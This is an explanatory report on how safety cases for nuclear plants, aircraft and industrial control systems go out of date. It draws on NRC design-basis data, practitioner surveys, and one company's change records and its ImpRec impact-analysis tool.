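# Keeping Safety Cases Current When Systems Change: Evidence from Industry

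## What a safety case is and how it goes out of date

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Operators and manufacturers write safety cases for nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and regulators, managers and crews rely on them to decide whether a system may run. Because the argument concerns one system in one setting, it can stop being true when either changes. Plants and aircraft stay in service for decades while their owners replace parts, extend the equipment's working life and put it to new uses, so someone has to keep the safety case up to date. Otherwise it becomes stale, meaning that it no longer matches the system, its use, or what people know about its hazards.

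### The parts of a safety case

*Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), published on the UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS site as guidance for its project teams, takes its definition of a safety case from the ministry's own standard. A safety case is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The guidance distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises the case at one moment, usually a project milestone. The case itself includes all the evidence and reasoning, which may be kept in several places.

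*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by Kelly and McDermid of the University of York, divides a safety case into four parts. The requirements are the safety objectives. The evidence is what engineers have learned about the system from study, analysis and test. The argument shows how the evidence meets the requirements, and the context holds the assumptions and operating limits within which the argument is valid. An argument consists of claims, which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the control system responds within five seconds". Large claims rest on smaller ones, and the smallest rest directly on evidence.

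Safety evidence includes safety analyses, system specifications, test results, reviews and source code, and practitioners usually have to deal with thousands of such items (De la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016, *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice*).

### A tank, a valve and a pump

In an invented example, a pump fills a closed tank. Once the tank is full, a relief valve must let liquid out as fast as the pump pushes it in, or the pressure will rise until the tank bursts. The pump delivers 90 litres a minute, and a test shows that the valve can pass 100. The safety case contains the claim that the valve can discharge everything the pump delivers, with 10 litres a minute to spare. The test result is evidence, the pump's delivery rate is context, and the comparison of the two rates is the argument.

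The pump wears out, and the maintenance team replaces it with one that delivers 130 litres a minute. The valve still passes 100 litres a minute, as the test showed, but the claim is now false because the other 30 litres have nowhere to go. An auditor who checked each item in the evidence file would find every test certificate in order, even though the valve's certificate no longer supports the claim.

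Change impact analysis means finding which parts of a system, its evidence and its safety argument a change affects. Checking the valve takes a minute, but finding everything else that depended on the old flow rate of 90 litres a minute takes longer. Suppose the safety case also claims that if the valve sticks shut, the operators have at least ten minutes after the high-level alarm to stop the pump. The old pump took 13 minutes to fill the 1,170 litres of space above the alarm level, but the new one takes 9. A team that only fitted a bigger valve would make the first claim true again but leave the claim about the alarm false.

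Kelly and McDermid call this spread of consequences a ripple effect and propose a procedure for tracing it. Engineers mark the item that the change calls into question, follow the links upward to every claim that relies on it, and decide which of those claims no longer hold. They then choose a repair and treat it as a new change, because it may break something else. Most safety standards require some analysis of this kind, but, as de la Vara and colleagues point out, they give only general guidance on how to do it, and some do not make clear when it is due.

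### Four ways to fall out of step

The new pump is the plainest case: someone modified the system and did not revise the argument.

A safety case can also go out of date when the hardware stays the same but the system's use or environment changes. If the plant begins to store a thicker liquid, the same valve may pass only 80 litres a minute, which is less than even the old pump delivers. Jaradat and Graydon point out in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* that an assumption valid in one context may fail in another. That context includes how people behave, as in Kelly and McDermid's example of a warning buzzer in British train cabs. The original argument assumes, perhaps without stating it, that drivers will heed the buzzer. If it sounds too often, drivers learn to cancel it by reflex, and the assumption fails without any change that an engineer would record.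 Changes like these are easy to miss because they look harmless. Under the ASEMS guidance, project teams revise the safety case when a system takes on a new role, when it stays in use beyond its design life, and even when the owner contracts out part of its safety management.

Knowledge of the hazards can change while the system and its use stay the same. Suppose someone recalibrates the flow meter from the valve test, finds that it read high, and works out that the valve passes only 85 litres a minute. The tank was therefore never safe enough, even with its old pump. Accidents elsewhere can also change what is known about the hazards. After a thrust reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air airliner, regulators added a requirement on inadvertent deployment, which safety arguments written before the accident then had to address.

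The remaining possibility is that the document never matched the system as built. For example, the drawings may specify a valve that passes 100 litres a minute when the fitter installed a smaller model that passes 70. Anyone could have found this mismatch on the first day by comparing the document with the plant, which is not true of a discovery about hazards. It is also the hardest kind of problem to catch by managing change well, because nothing changed. Nearly all the prompts for revision in the ASEMS guidance are events, such as a modification, an accident or a new activity, although they also include findings from maintenance and inspection. The guidance covers the gap with a separate duty to challenge the evidence and arguments throughout the system's life, trying to refute them. Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, thought that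 this seldom happened. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he complained of safety cases for old aircraft that described them "as designed" and ignored their age and deterioration.

### What US nuclear plants have instead

Every UK nuclear site licence includes a condition that requires safety cases. US nuclear plants have no document with that name, but two things do the same job. One is the final safety analysis report (FSAR), which describes a plant's design and analyses possible accidents. It is meant to show that the plant can run safely within its design basis, meaning the functions the equipment must perform and the limits the designers set for it.

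The other is the licensing basis, the wider set of requirements, commitments and analyses on which the plant's licence rests. The federal definition, in eCFR's *§ 54.3 Definitions*, covers the regulations that apply to the plant, its exemptions, its written commitments to the regulator, and the design basis documented in the most recent FSAR. It also includes all changes to those commitments over the life of the licence, so keeping the licensing basis current is part of the definition. Under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.59, plants may make some changes without asking the regulator first.

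In Kelly and McDermid's terms, the regulations are the requirements, the FSAR's analyses are much of the evidence, and the design basis is much of the context. The argument connecting them is less explicit than in a document built around claims, so a reader may have to reconstruct it. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treat the two traditions as comparable. When they compared their approaches to advanced reactors, they found much common ground in what they called "safety case assessment reviews".

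### When a stale document hides a hazard

A safety case can be out of date while the system remains safe. If the maintenance team had fitted a pump that delivers 95 litres a minute, the documented figure of 90 would be wrong, but the valve could still handle the flow. Kelly and McDermid recommend building such margins into an argument, along with independent lines of evidence. In their example, a reactor's automatic shutdown system must respond in under 5 seconds. An analysis of the software gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4. When engineers then learn that the analysis tool had a flaw, the test result still supports the claim with time to spare, but the argument is weaker than the one the regulator accepted.

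Harmless errors like this matter because the next engineer starts from them. Suppose someone later proposes a part that raises the pump's delivery by 8 litres a minute. On paper the new total is 98, which is within the 100 the valve can pass, but the actual total is 103, which is more than the valve can handle.

In *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000), NRC staff tried to estimate how many mismatches are harmless. At the time, US plants had to report to the NRC any condition outside their design basis. The staff read every event report for 1997 and found 563 that involved what they called a design-basis issue. They set aside 114 on earthquakes and fire, where methods of estimating risk were too uncertain, and screened the other 449. About 22 percent of those were potentially significant for risk. The rest carried minimal risk or none. In the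 cases with no risk, only the analysis or its paperwork was deficient, and the remedy was to correct or complete it.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), which advises the NRC, read a draft of the study. In a September 2000 letter with the same title as the study, the ACRS concluded that design faults of this kind contribute little to risk and suggested that plants should have to report fewer of them. There are two reasons to be cautious about this conclusion. The NRC staff noted that plants typically called the risk minimal because the reactor was shut down when they made the report, even where several safety systems had been outside their design basis for several operating cycles. Also, of the five events in 1997 that the NRC classed as precursors to a possible core-damage accident, three involved design-basis issues. Five events are too few to support a rate, but they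 show that some of these faults were dangerous.

### Why "how often" is hard to answer

To judge how serious the problem is, we would need to know how often safety cases go out of date, how much effort it takes to keep them current, and why upkeep fails when it does. How often they go out of date is the hardest to measure, because people count mismatches only where they look for them.

In the NRC data, the number of reports rose when people looked harder for problems. The 563 reports made up 29 percent of the 1,975 event reports that the country's 110 plants filed in 1997, an average of 5.1 per plant with a median of 3. The number was only 155 in 1985, but the plants had not become almost four times worse since then. The count jumped in 1988, after a new programme of inspections began, and again in 1996 and 1997, after design problems at the Millstone plant had turned the NRC's attention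 to the subject. Of the 357 reports that said how the problem was found, two thirds came from deliberate searches or follow-up to a warning, and one third from chance findings during other work.

A count of zero is no more reliable. Twenty plants reported no design-basis issues in 1997, and 13 of them had received fewer than the median number of engineering inspection hours. Inspectors carried out comprehensive design inspections at four of the twenty and found potential issues that still had to be resolved. Even a mismatch that has been found may not be counted. From 1990 to 1993, the NRC carried out 75 inspections of electrical systems and found 620 issues, which its staff judged that plants had significantly under-reported. Inspectors spend more time at plants that already worry them, which complicates the link between inspection hours and issues found. The link is still strong enough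 that a rising count cannot, by itself, show that documents are getting worse.

Estimating how often a change leaves the safety case wrong requires the number of changes as well as the number of errors. Plant modifications were a contributing cause in 14 percent of the 1997 reports, or roughly 79. The study does not give the number of modifications the plants made, so those 79 could be one modification in ten or one in a thousand. Research on other industries had the same gap. De la Vara and colleagues reviewed the literature before their own survey and found that earlier work noted many of the difficulties of impact analysis but did not show how often they occur.

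The effort of updating a safety case is easier to observe than the errors, because companies record hours and costs even when they don't record errors. The number of links to check drives this effort. A safety case typically contains hundreds of references to other documents, and *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review, describes the industrial process as still manual, error-prone and expensive. The review also found that the methods researchers have proposed flag more items than a change affects. Kelly and McDermid's procedure does this by design, and an engineer must then rule out each false alarm.

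Kelly and McDermid drew on published work and conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce to explain why safety cases go out of date. Engineers fail to recognise that a small change matters, or they cannot trace its indirect effects through pages of prose. Often the original authors never wrote down their assumptions. These are all failures to handle change, but the NRC figures suggest that change accounts for only some of the mismatches. Plants could cite several causes per report, and in 70 percent of the 1997 reports they cited a design error dating from the original licensing, five times the share in which they cited a modification. Some of that gap may exist because inspectors were examining original designs at ageing plants. But if the figures are even roughly right, most of a plant's mismatches were there when it opened, and handling every modification perfectly would not have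 prevented them.

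## What practitioners say in surveys

The NRC's counts come from one industry and include only the mismatches that someone found and reported. Researchers can use a questionnaire to ask engineers in many industries how they usually handle a change, whether or not anything went wrong. But they have to trust the answers, because they never see the respondents' safety cases.

In 2016, de la Vara and colleagues published a survey in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* of how practitioners manage safety evidence and analyse the impact of changes. They believed it was the largest such study so far. The results led them to suspect that many practitioners don't maintain their safety cases properly. They may well be right, but practitioners who did maintain them properly could have given much the same answers.

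### Who answered

De la Vara, Borg, Wnuk and Moonen ran a 23-question online survey from 21 November 2013 to 11 January 2014. They sought people who had worked on change impact analysis for safety evidence, whether they supplied, checked or requested the evidence. Before the launch, they ran two pilots with three people each and cut six questions.

De la Vara, Borg and colleagues advertised the survey in 50 LinkedIn groups and on two mailing lists, and wrote to practitioners they knew and to people who had answered an earlier survey, according to their technical report, *Survey on Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis in Practice* (2014). They received 129 responses and rejected 28 that contained only background information and four that they judged careless, which left 97. Of these, 46 came through LinkedIn, 34 through personal invitations, 15 through the mailing lists and 2 through forwarded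 invitations.

The 97 respondents came from 16 application domains and had worked in 28 countries, but were concentrated in a few domains and countries. Aerospace was the main domain for 35 respondents and avionics for another 9, so aircraft and space systems account for almost half the sample. Another 13 worked mainly on cars. Only 22 worked mainly in railways, defence, oil and gas, or nuclear power, where safety cases are common, and just two of them were in nuclear power. Most respondents were engineers or managers, and 58 had at least five years' experience of impact analysis.

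### Safety cases and the documents around them

The questionnaire listed 14 kinds of document that can serve as safety evidence, including the safety case. Respondents reported how often changes to the body of evidence affected each kind. They could choose never, few projects, some projects, most projects or every project, or say they didn't know.

Seventy-three respondents said how often changes affected the safety case. Of these, 35 (48 percent) said it happened in most or all projects, 17 said some projects, 16 said few and five said never.

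De la Vara and colleagues found it worrying that 28.8 percent of respondents said changes never or seldom affected the safety case. A safety case depends on many other documents, and good practice is to build it up in steps alongside them, so the researchers expected it to change often. But the figure is less striking beside those for safety analyses (27 percent) and design specifications (26 percent). The share who reported an effect in most or all projects was slightly higher for safety cases (48 percent) than for requirements (45 percent).

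Given this comparison, the 28.8 percent alone doesn't show that engineers treat safety cases worse than other evidence. An average score could still be too low, though, because a document that cites hundreds of others should need revision more often than most of them.

The researchers' concern also rests on a second result, about which documents change together. They calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which here measures whether respondents who reported a high frequency for one thing also did so for another. A value of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers called anything above 0.59 strong. For example, respondents whose requirements often triggered an impact analysis also tended to report that changes often affected their source code, with a correlation of 0.64.

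They found no such link for safety cases. For each of the 14 kinds of document, there was no strong correlation between how often it triggered the analysis and how often changes affected the safety case. If changes to requirements or designs regularly led to a revised safety case, we would expect at least some of these correlations to be strong.

This result is limited evidence for three reasons. The correlations are across respondents, so they can't show what happened to a safety case after a particular requirement changed. The researchers also published only the strong correlations, so a value of 0.55 and a value of zero both appear as a blank. Finally, safety cases did have strong correlations when the researchers looked only at which documents changes affected, which suggests that safety cases do change along with the documents most closely related to them. Respondents who said that changes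 often affected their safety analyses tended to say the same of their safety cases, with a correlation of 0.74, and the correlations for requirements and for assumptions and operating conditions were both 0.61.

### Mostly by hand

Respondents also rated, on a five-level scale, how much software helped them analyse the impact of a change. The lowest level was "fully manual", which meant, for instance, reading the documentation and asking colleagues. When the change began in a safety case, 56.1 percent said the analysis was fully manual. For changes to assumptions and operating conditions, the figure was 68.1 percent, the highest for any of the 14 kinds of document. The lowest figures were for links between documents (25.3 percent) and source code (31.5 percent).

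The result for assumptions matters more for upkeep than the result for safety cases. In the tank example, the pump's delivery rate is an operating condition. When an engineer learns that it has changed, they must find every claim that depends on it, and at most of the respondents' workplaces no software would help the engineer do this. De la Vara and colleagues point out that poor handling of changed assumptions led to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Respondents also reported that changes affected recorded assumptions and operating conditions less often than most other kinds of document, and about 44 percent said this never happened or happened in few projects.

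Only 23 of the 84 people who answered the questions on tools named one they used for safety cases. Ten used software their own organisation had built and four used Microsoft Word, according to the technical report by de la Vara and colleagues. Three used ASCE, a commercial program for writing and managing safety cases.

Manual work isn't necessarily bad, and some engineers defend it. The researchers expected it to be slow and error-prone, but they didn't measure how often people missed something, with or without tools.

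### What makes the analysis difficult

The researchers took 13 difficulties from earlier publications and asked practitioners how often they had encountered them. Ninety responded. The table shows nine of the difficulties and combines the answers "most projects" and "every project".

| Difficulty | Most or every project | Never |
|---|---|---|
| Too little tool support | 50% | 11% |
| Estimating the effort that a change will take | 47% | 4% |
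| Too many documents to trace | 41% | 8% |
| Links between documents too coarse to show the consequences | 38% | 10% |
| Too few links between documents | 37% | 6% |
| Working out how a change affects system safety | 33% | 4% |
| Long time needed to evaluate the consequences | 32% | 6% |
| No systematic process | 31% | 12% |
| Assessors not confident that the change was handled properly | 20% | 20% |

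The sixth row is the most relevant to safety cases, because a team that doesn't know how a change affects safety can't know whether its safety case still holds. A third of the respondents had trouble working out a change's effect on safety in most or all of their projects, and only four people in ninety had never had this trouble.

Respondents also described, in their own words, problems that a list of documents would not solve. Some mentioned schedule pressure, a shortage of competent staff, and managers who didn't understand the risks. Others described changes that involved suppliers, customers and lawyers with different interests. One complained of links that showed two documents were connected but not why, so no one could tell whether a change undermined the justification.

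More experienced practitioners reported difficulties only slightly less often. De la Vara and colleagues compared people's years of experience and number of projects with how often they met each difficulty, and found correlations from −0.10 to −0.32, with an average of −0.19. The researchers concluded that experience rarely makes the problems go away, but they also suggested that the problems may be obvious enough for newcomers to notice at once. Companies may also give their hardest changes to their most experienced engineers, which would hide any benefit of experience. The survey questioned each person once, so it can't show whether anyone got better at the work over time. Its results still make it less likely that a company could solve the problem just by assigning senior staff.

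More automation seemed to help little, as respondents with more automated impact analysis complained about tool support almost as often as everyone else (the average correlation was −0.15). The researchers suggest that engineers want tools that guide them through a change as well as flag the documents it may affect. Of the 76 respondents who suggested improvements to impact analysis, 67 percent asked for better information (such as clearer links, guidance or training), 46 percent for better processes and 36 percent for better tools. Only three people mentioned safety cases.

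### Do the answers show neglect?

De la Vara and colleagues wrote that their study appeared to be the first to show empirically that "many practitioners might not be adequately managing safety case evolution". They based this on three observations. The median answer was that safety cases changed in only "some projects", while six other kinds of document triggered an impact analysis in "most projects". More than a quarter of respondents had seldom or never seen safety cases change. None of the documents that triggered an analysis correlated strongly with changes to the safety case.

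The first observation is weaker than it looks. When the survey asked how often changes affected each of 14 kinds of document, the median answer was "some projects" or lower for all except the results of manual reviews and inspections. The gap between documents that trigger an analysis and documents that change afterwards is therefore hardly specific to safety cases.

The researchers themselves gave three possible explanations for their results, and only one of them is neglect.

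Timing may explain this. If engineers write the safety case late in a project, most of the other documents will have stopped changing before the safety case refers to them. This fits a group of respondents who mostly described development work. The researchers warn that writing a safety case late invites confirmation bias, in which engineers look for evidence to support a conclusion they have already reached. But the finished document could still match the system when it enters service.

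Many changes may also leave the argument intact. If the maintenance team replaces the tank's pump with another make that delivers the same 90 litres a minute, the parts list and the drawings change, but every claim about the valve and the alarm remains true. An engineer who checks those claims and leaves them unchanged has done the job properly.

The last explanation, which worried the researchers, is that engineers change the evidence without checking how the changes affect the safety case. This would leave safety cases out of date.

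The questionnaire asked how often changes affected safety cases, not how often they should have led to a revision, so it can't distinguish an engineer who checked carefully and found no effect from one who didn't check. Either could answer "never". Some respondents may also have answered "never" because their projects had no safety case. The form offered "I don't know" but not "not applicable", and few respondents worked to standards that call for building a safety case in steps. The researchers name two such standards, the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, which four respondents had worked with, and the railway standard EN 50129, which seven had worked with. By comparison, 33 had worked with DO-178, the standard for aircraft software.

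For these reasons, the true share of safety cases that are stale could be much lower or much higher than 28.8 percent. The survey provides better evidence of a weak process, which makes stale safety cases more likely. Over half the respondents did the work by hand, and a third regularly struggled to determine how a change affected safety.

### The limits of the sample

Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so there is no response rate, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. This could make industry practice look better or worse than it is. The researchers wanted people who had done impact analysis, which leaves out companies that skip it, and these presumably have the worst safety cases. But engineers who are frustrated with impact analysis have more reason to spend 20 minutes on a questionnaire about it.

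The survey's introduction may also have encouraged complaints about tools. The survey was part of OPENCOSS, a European project to build open-source software for safety assurance, and the introduction told respondents that their answers would help the project develop solutions. Insufficient tool support was the most frequent difficulty, and half the respondents reported it in most or all of their projects. The introduction's wording could explain some of this result, but probably not all of it.

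Respondents also answered from memory, on a scale that used words such as "few" and "some" instead of numbers. Those words differ little for someone who has worked on only three projects, and 43 of the 97 respondents had worked on fewer than five. Company records avoid this problem, and Borg and colleagues had already examined more than 10,000 impact analysis reports from one company.

The survey provides the least evidence about systems already in service. Its introduction asked people to answer about projects to develop safety-critical systems. Of the 84 respondents who described when they did impact analysis, 51 percent had done it in most or all projects while a new system was still in development. For modifications during maintenance, the figure was 23 percent, and another 24 percent had never done it at that stage. Some respondents did deal with existing systems, since 43 percent had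 often analysed changes when a modified system needed a new certificate. But recertification is a formal event for which an assessor expects documents. Safety cases are more likely to become outdated between such events, through small repairs, new habits and changed uses that nobody submits for approval.

The choice of respondents adds to this gap. Once a plant or an aircraft is in service, its operator usually has to keep the safety case current. Yet only one of the 97 respondents worked for an organisation that used such systems, while more than half worked for companies that developed them. The survey therefore mostly records how manufacturers handle changes before delivery.

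### The survey of 52 practitioners

An earlier survey of safety evidence in general supports the finding about manual work. In *Evidence management for compliance of critical systems with safety standards*, Nair, De La Vara and colleagues (2015) asked 52 practitioners how they collected and structured their evidence and how they judged whether it was adequate. They also asked what practitioners did when one piece of evidence changed, including how they checked the effect on other evidence and whether they kept a record of it.

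The answers suggested that practitioners managed changes to evidence mainly by hand. Nair and colleagues concluded that industry would benefit from more tool support for collecting and handling evidence. Respondents in both surveys also reported difficulties such as tracing evidence, applying safety standards, reusing components, and gaining confidence in the evidence.

The agreement between the two surveys is weaker evidence because they aren't fully independent. De la Vara worked on both, and his team invited people from the first survey to take part in the second, so some people may have answered both. The earlier survey also covered changes in less depth and didn't compare kinds of document, so the later one is the better source on safety cases.

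### Surveys since then

The answers from the winter of 2013 are almost 13 years old, and later studies don't show whether practice has improved. Most of those studies cover assurance cases, a broader term for structured arguments that a system is safe, secure or otherwise fit for use. They are also smaller and used different questions, so there is no later figure to compare with the 56.1 percent who worked by hand.

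*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) summarises two questionnaires. In 2016, Doss and Kelly surveyed 31 practitioners about agile development, in which teams build a system in short cycles and change it often. Most recognised that they should re-evaluate the assurance case regularly, though they may not do so when a deadline approaches. Doss and Kelly proposed building the case in increments as the system grows.

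In the other questionnaire, 31 practitioners and researchers answered questions about how assurance cases relate to requirements engineering, the work of deciding what a system must do. They thought developing an assurance case was beneficial, but regulatory requirements drove most of the development. If regulatory requirements also drive most upkeep, teams will revise the document when a regulator is due to read it and have less reason to revise it in between. The questionnaire didn't test this, and doing so would require evidence from inspections.

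*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports a study in which scalability and change management were the most significant challenges, and the lack of tools made both worse. In interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng and Metoyer (2018) also heard about missing tools, poor integration with other work and a shortage of experienced people. A few of the 2024 paper's own participants mentioned tools as a challenge, but tools weren't a significant theme.

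Researchers have built tools that trace the effects of a change through an assurance case, so the tools may be more advanced than industry practice. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) finds little reported use of them in industry and argues that practitioners will lack confidence in them until more is reported. The paper covers security cases, which argue that a system can withstand attack and need updating even more often than safety cases because the threats keep changing. It found no tool that connected a security case to a system such as an intrusion detection system, so that new evidence from the running system would update the argument.

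## What company change records and interviews show about effort

Surveys rely on what engineers remember, but some companies keep a written record of every change. The most detailed research on such records covers one large, unnamed power and automation company that makes control systems for industrial plants. Markus Borg of Lund University and his co-authors mined the company's records, interviewed 14 engineers and gave two teams a tool to help with impact analysis. The system they studied dates from the 1980s, has more than a million lines of code and needs a safety certificate. Their work provides much more detail about what engineers write down for each change than about how long it takes them.

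### The form behind each change

Before changing any source code, a developer at this company has to analyse the impact of the change and write a report. The developer attaches it to the relevant entry in the issue tracker, the database where the company logs faults and requests. In the report, the developer answers about a dozen questions. Some are about the fault, such as whether it is safety-critical, which versions have it, what caused it and how long the repair will take. For six of the questions, the developer has to list specific items: code files, library components, documents, test cases, user manuals, and the requirements that testers must check again.

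The reports become a central part of the safety case, which the company presents to an external assessor when development ends. In *Enabling Traceability Reuse for Impact Analyses*, Borg, Gotel and Wnuk (2013) exported 26,120 issues logged between 2000 and 2012 and found that 4,845 of them (19 percent) had an impact analysis report. The rest included duplicates, faults that nobody could reproduce, postponed changes, and changes that touched only documents or test code, for which the company didn't require a report. A later export contained more than 13,000 reports, but the detailed breakdown covers the first 4,845.

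The researchers counted the affected items other than code, because engineers had more trouble finding those. The reports contained 9,395 references to 1,259 different items. Of these references, 43 percent were to individual requirements, 25 percent to hardware descriptions and 24 percent to test specifications. The researchers couldn't classify the other 8 percent.

More than a third of the reports (1,814) named no such item. An engineer at the company explained that developers often write that the change concerns a detail too small for any document to cover. The researchers didn't check the reports against the documents, so this may be true, or the developers may not have looked. The remaining 3,031 reports named about three items each.

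Only 42 of the 4,845 issues were flagged as safety-critical, so developers completed the full form for more than a hundred unflagged issues for every flagged one. This effort wasn't necessarily wasted, because developers use the analysis to find out whether a harmless-looking repair affects something important. But having to complete the form for so many unflagged issues may help explain why some developers resented it.

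### Hours per change

The records don't show how long the analysis took. The only time requested on the form is a forecast for the repair and its verification. For *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016), Borg, de la Vara and Wnuk tried to estimate the analysis time from time stamps, using the gap between the day a developer received an issue and the day the report arrived. When they showed engineers the results for their own issues, none thought the gap reflected the effort, since developers work on several products at once and leave low-priority issues waiting. The number of later edits to a report was also a poor measure of difficulty, because many edits only corrected typing errors.

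The remaining evidence comes from interviews with ten developers, three managers and one safety engineer, six of them in Sweden and eight in India. Two interviewees estimated that the average analysis took under an hour, three said one to two hours, four said four to six hours, and three said one to two days. Two senior developers in India said that even their longest analyses took 15 to 20 minutes, while two other interviewees said theirs could take a week.

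Borg and his co-authors concluded that a developer spends roughly 50 to 100 hours a year on impact analysis, which is one analysis a week at one to two hours each. That would be 3 to 6 percent of a 1,700-hour working year.

This estimate is fragile because both the length and the frequency of analyses are uncertain. Seven interviewees gave an average longer than two hours, and at four to six hours each, a weekly analysis would take 200 to 300 hours a year. *From Bugs to Decision Support*, Borg's doctoral thesis (2015), reports an average of two analyses a month from the initial interviews, which at one to two hours each would take 24 to 48 hours a year. Answers from the same group of engineers therefore support estimates from about 24 to 300 hours a year.

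Part of the disagreement is over what counts as impact analysis. To understand a fault, a developer may have to set up a test environment and step through the code. One senior developer said this work would take almost as long without the formal analysis. If so, the safety case adds fewer hours than the estimates suggest. Another senior engineer estimated that the analysis takes a tenth of the time needed to resolve an issue, or about four hours for a week's work and one hour for a day's.

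The estimates cover finding and listing what a change affects, but not revising the listed documents, rerunning the tests, assembling the safety case or answering the assessor. Nobody has published the hours for those tasks at this company, so the total effort of keeping its safety case current is unknown.

The company avoided some of the work by grouping changes. Early in a project, engineers packaged new features together and wrote one comprehensive analysis. Once the code was complete and formal verification began, they analysed each correction separately.

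### What engineers found burdensome

The most common general complaint was about motivation. Engineers, mostly in Sweden, struggled to see why the company needed such thorough analyses. Junior staff talked about motivating themselves, while senior staff talked about motivating others. The second most common complaint was the volume of documents, which the three most senior engineers all raised. Another interviewee had no way of knowing whether his own answers were right: "I cannot evaluate it. I am the judge."

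The engineers had more trouble deciding which requirements a change affected, which documents to update, and which tests to run than finding the affected code, which none of them named as a major difficulty. A senior developer said the tests a change affects indirectly were especially hard to identify, and another pointed out that developers don't work with requirements continuously. Several engineers in India had the most trouble with the questions about a fault's root cause and how the company could have avoided it. Those answers may help prevent future faults but do little to show what a change affects.

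The formal links between documents were of limited help. According to Borg and colleagues, the company maintained links from requirements through design and code to tests, but only for safety-classified parts of the system. Engineers couldn't routinely follow them backwards from a fault in the code to the requirement behind it. Borg, Alégroth and Runeson used the same 14 interviews in *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017). They found that engineers also searched databases, browsed documents and asked colleagues, and that some didn't consider the links particularly useful. Kelly and McDermid's procedure for tracing a change depends on such links, so it would have been hard to follow at this company.

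The interviews show that developers write these reports largely for other people. In Borg's thesis, a Swedish team leader says that the reports have very limited value during a project and "just live on parallel to the project", although he accepts that other roles may find them more useful near the end. A colleague on his team said that the safety team polishes the answers before the assessor sees them, because otherwise the assessor would demand new work and hold up development for two years. This is one man's account, but it gives a motive for keeping reports brief that is unrelated to how far a change spreads. Only one of the 14 interviewees was a safety engineer, so the interviews can't show how safety engineers and developers differ.

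Senior engineers were slightly more likely to consider the analysis important, and one recalled many repairs that had introduced new faults. A junior developer thought people didn't take the analyses seriously and proposed that someone review each one before its author submitted it. The company already reviewed the reports internally before audits, but by then a developer might have to return to a change made long ago. One junior developer had to update an analysis from half a year earlier.

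### A tool that learns from old reports

Borg and his colleagues built a tool called ImpRec to reuse the knowledge in old reports. A developer pastes in the description of a new fault, and ImpRec finds past issues with similar wording. It then collects the items that developers listed for those issues and for issues linked to them. It ranks these items by how similar the old issues are to the new fault and how often the items appear.

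The researchers first tested ImpRec on the company's history. They gave it the 4,249 reports written before July 2010 and used it to predict the items that developers had listed in the next 596. ImpRec's ten highest-ranked suggestions included about 40 percent of those items. *Supporting Change Impact Analysis Using a Recommendation System* (Borg, Wnuk and colleagues, 2016) also reports this result. ImpRec could have found at most 80 percent, because a fifth of the references were to items that no earlier report had mentioned. About one suggestion in twenty was correct.

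From March to December 2014, two teams tried the tool in their daily work. Ten of the eleven people with access used it, in a total of 43 sessions that typically lasted about five minutes. In 30 of the sessions, the engineer marked at least one of the tool's suggestions as relevant.

Most of the participants who commented on ImpRec liked it, with reservations. The developer who used it most said he already knew about most of its recommendations. His team leader called the prototype "clearly useful" and thought it could help developers with requirements and system tests, but he warned that it could also pass on old mistakes. The company's most junior participant liked being able to find similar faults and see how people had fixed them. Two senior developers in India gave no comments. Three of the four Swedish participants had volunteered, which may have made the feedback more favorable. The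 study didn't compare how long an analysis took with and without the tool, so it doesn't show whether ImpRec saved any time.

The trial also gives rare evidence of what impact analyses leave out. ImpRec suggested 49 items that the formal reports also listed, and 29 more (37 percent of the combined total) that engineers marked as relevant but that were missing from the reports. This isn't a reliable omission rate, because twelve of the sessions had no finished report to compare with, and eight of the 29 items came from a product manager who reads such reports but seldom writes them. Some items marked as relevant may also not have been affected by the change. Still, one of the Swedish developers guessed that the reports covered only 75 percent of what they should.

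If the reports omit affected items, the test on historical data underestimated ImpRec's accuracy, because it counted a correct suggestion as wrong whenever the developer had missed the item. The researchers had assumed the old reports were correct because the company reviewed them thoroughly for the safety case. Omissions would be a larger problem for safety assessment, because assessors rely on the same reports.

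### Making the cost follow the size of the change

ImpRec helps with one part of the work, finding what a change affects. The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of UK defence contractors including BAE Systems and AgustaWestland, wanted to reduce the cost of recertifying a system after a change by making it depend on the size of the change. Its members had found that, for all but the most trivial changes, the cost depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. For many changes, it approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification, according to Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007) in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*.

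These companies were well placed to know their own costs, but they were also proposing a remedy, which gave them a reason to describe the problem as severe. Fenn and colleagues published no figures in money or hours, so nobody outside the companies can check the comparison.

The group's remedy was to divide the safety case into modules that match the parts of the design. Each module records what its part guarantees and what it depends on from other parts. In the tank example, the pump's module might guarantee that the pump never delivers more than 100 litres a minute. The valve can pass that much, and the 1,170 litres of space above the alarm level would take 11.7 minutes to fill, so the operators would still have their ten minutes. If the maintenance team fits a pump that delivers 95 litres a minute, they only have to revise the pump's module. A pump that delivers 130 litres a minute breaks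 the guarantee, and the recorded dependencies show the team that the valve and the alarm both rely on it.

If the argument for the valve cites a particular claim in the pump's module, rewriting that claim still means editing the valve's module. The group therefore recorded which claim supports which in a separate "contract" between modules. When the pump's argument changes but its guarantee still holds, engineers update the contract and do not have to edit the valve's module.

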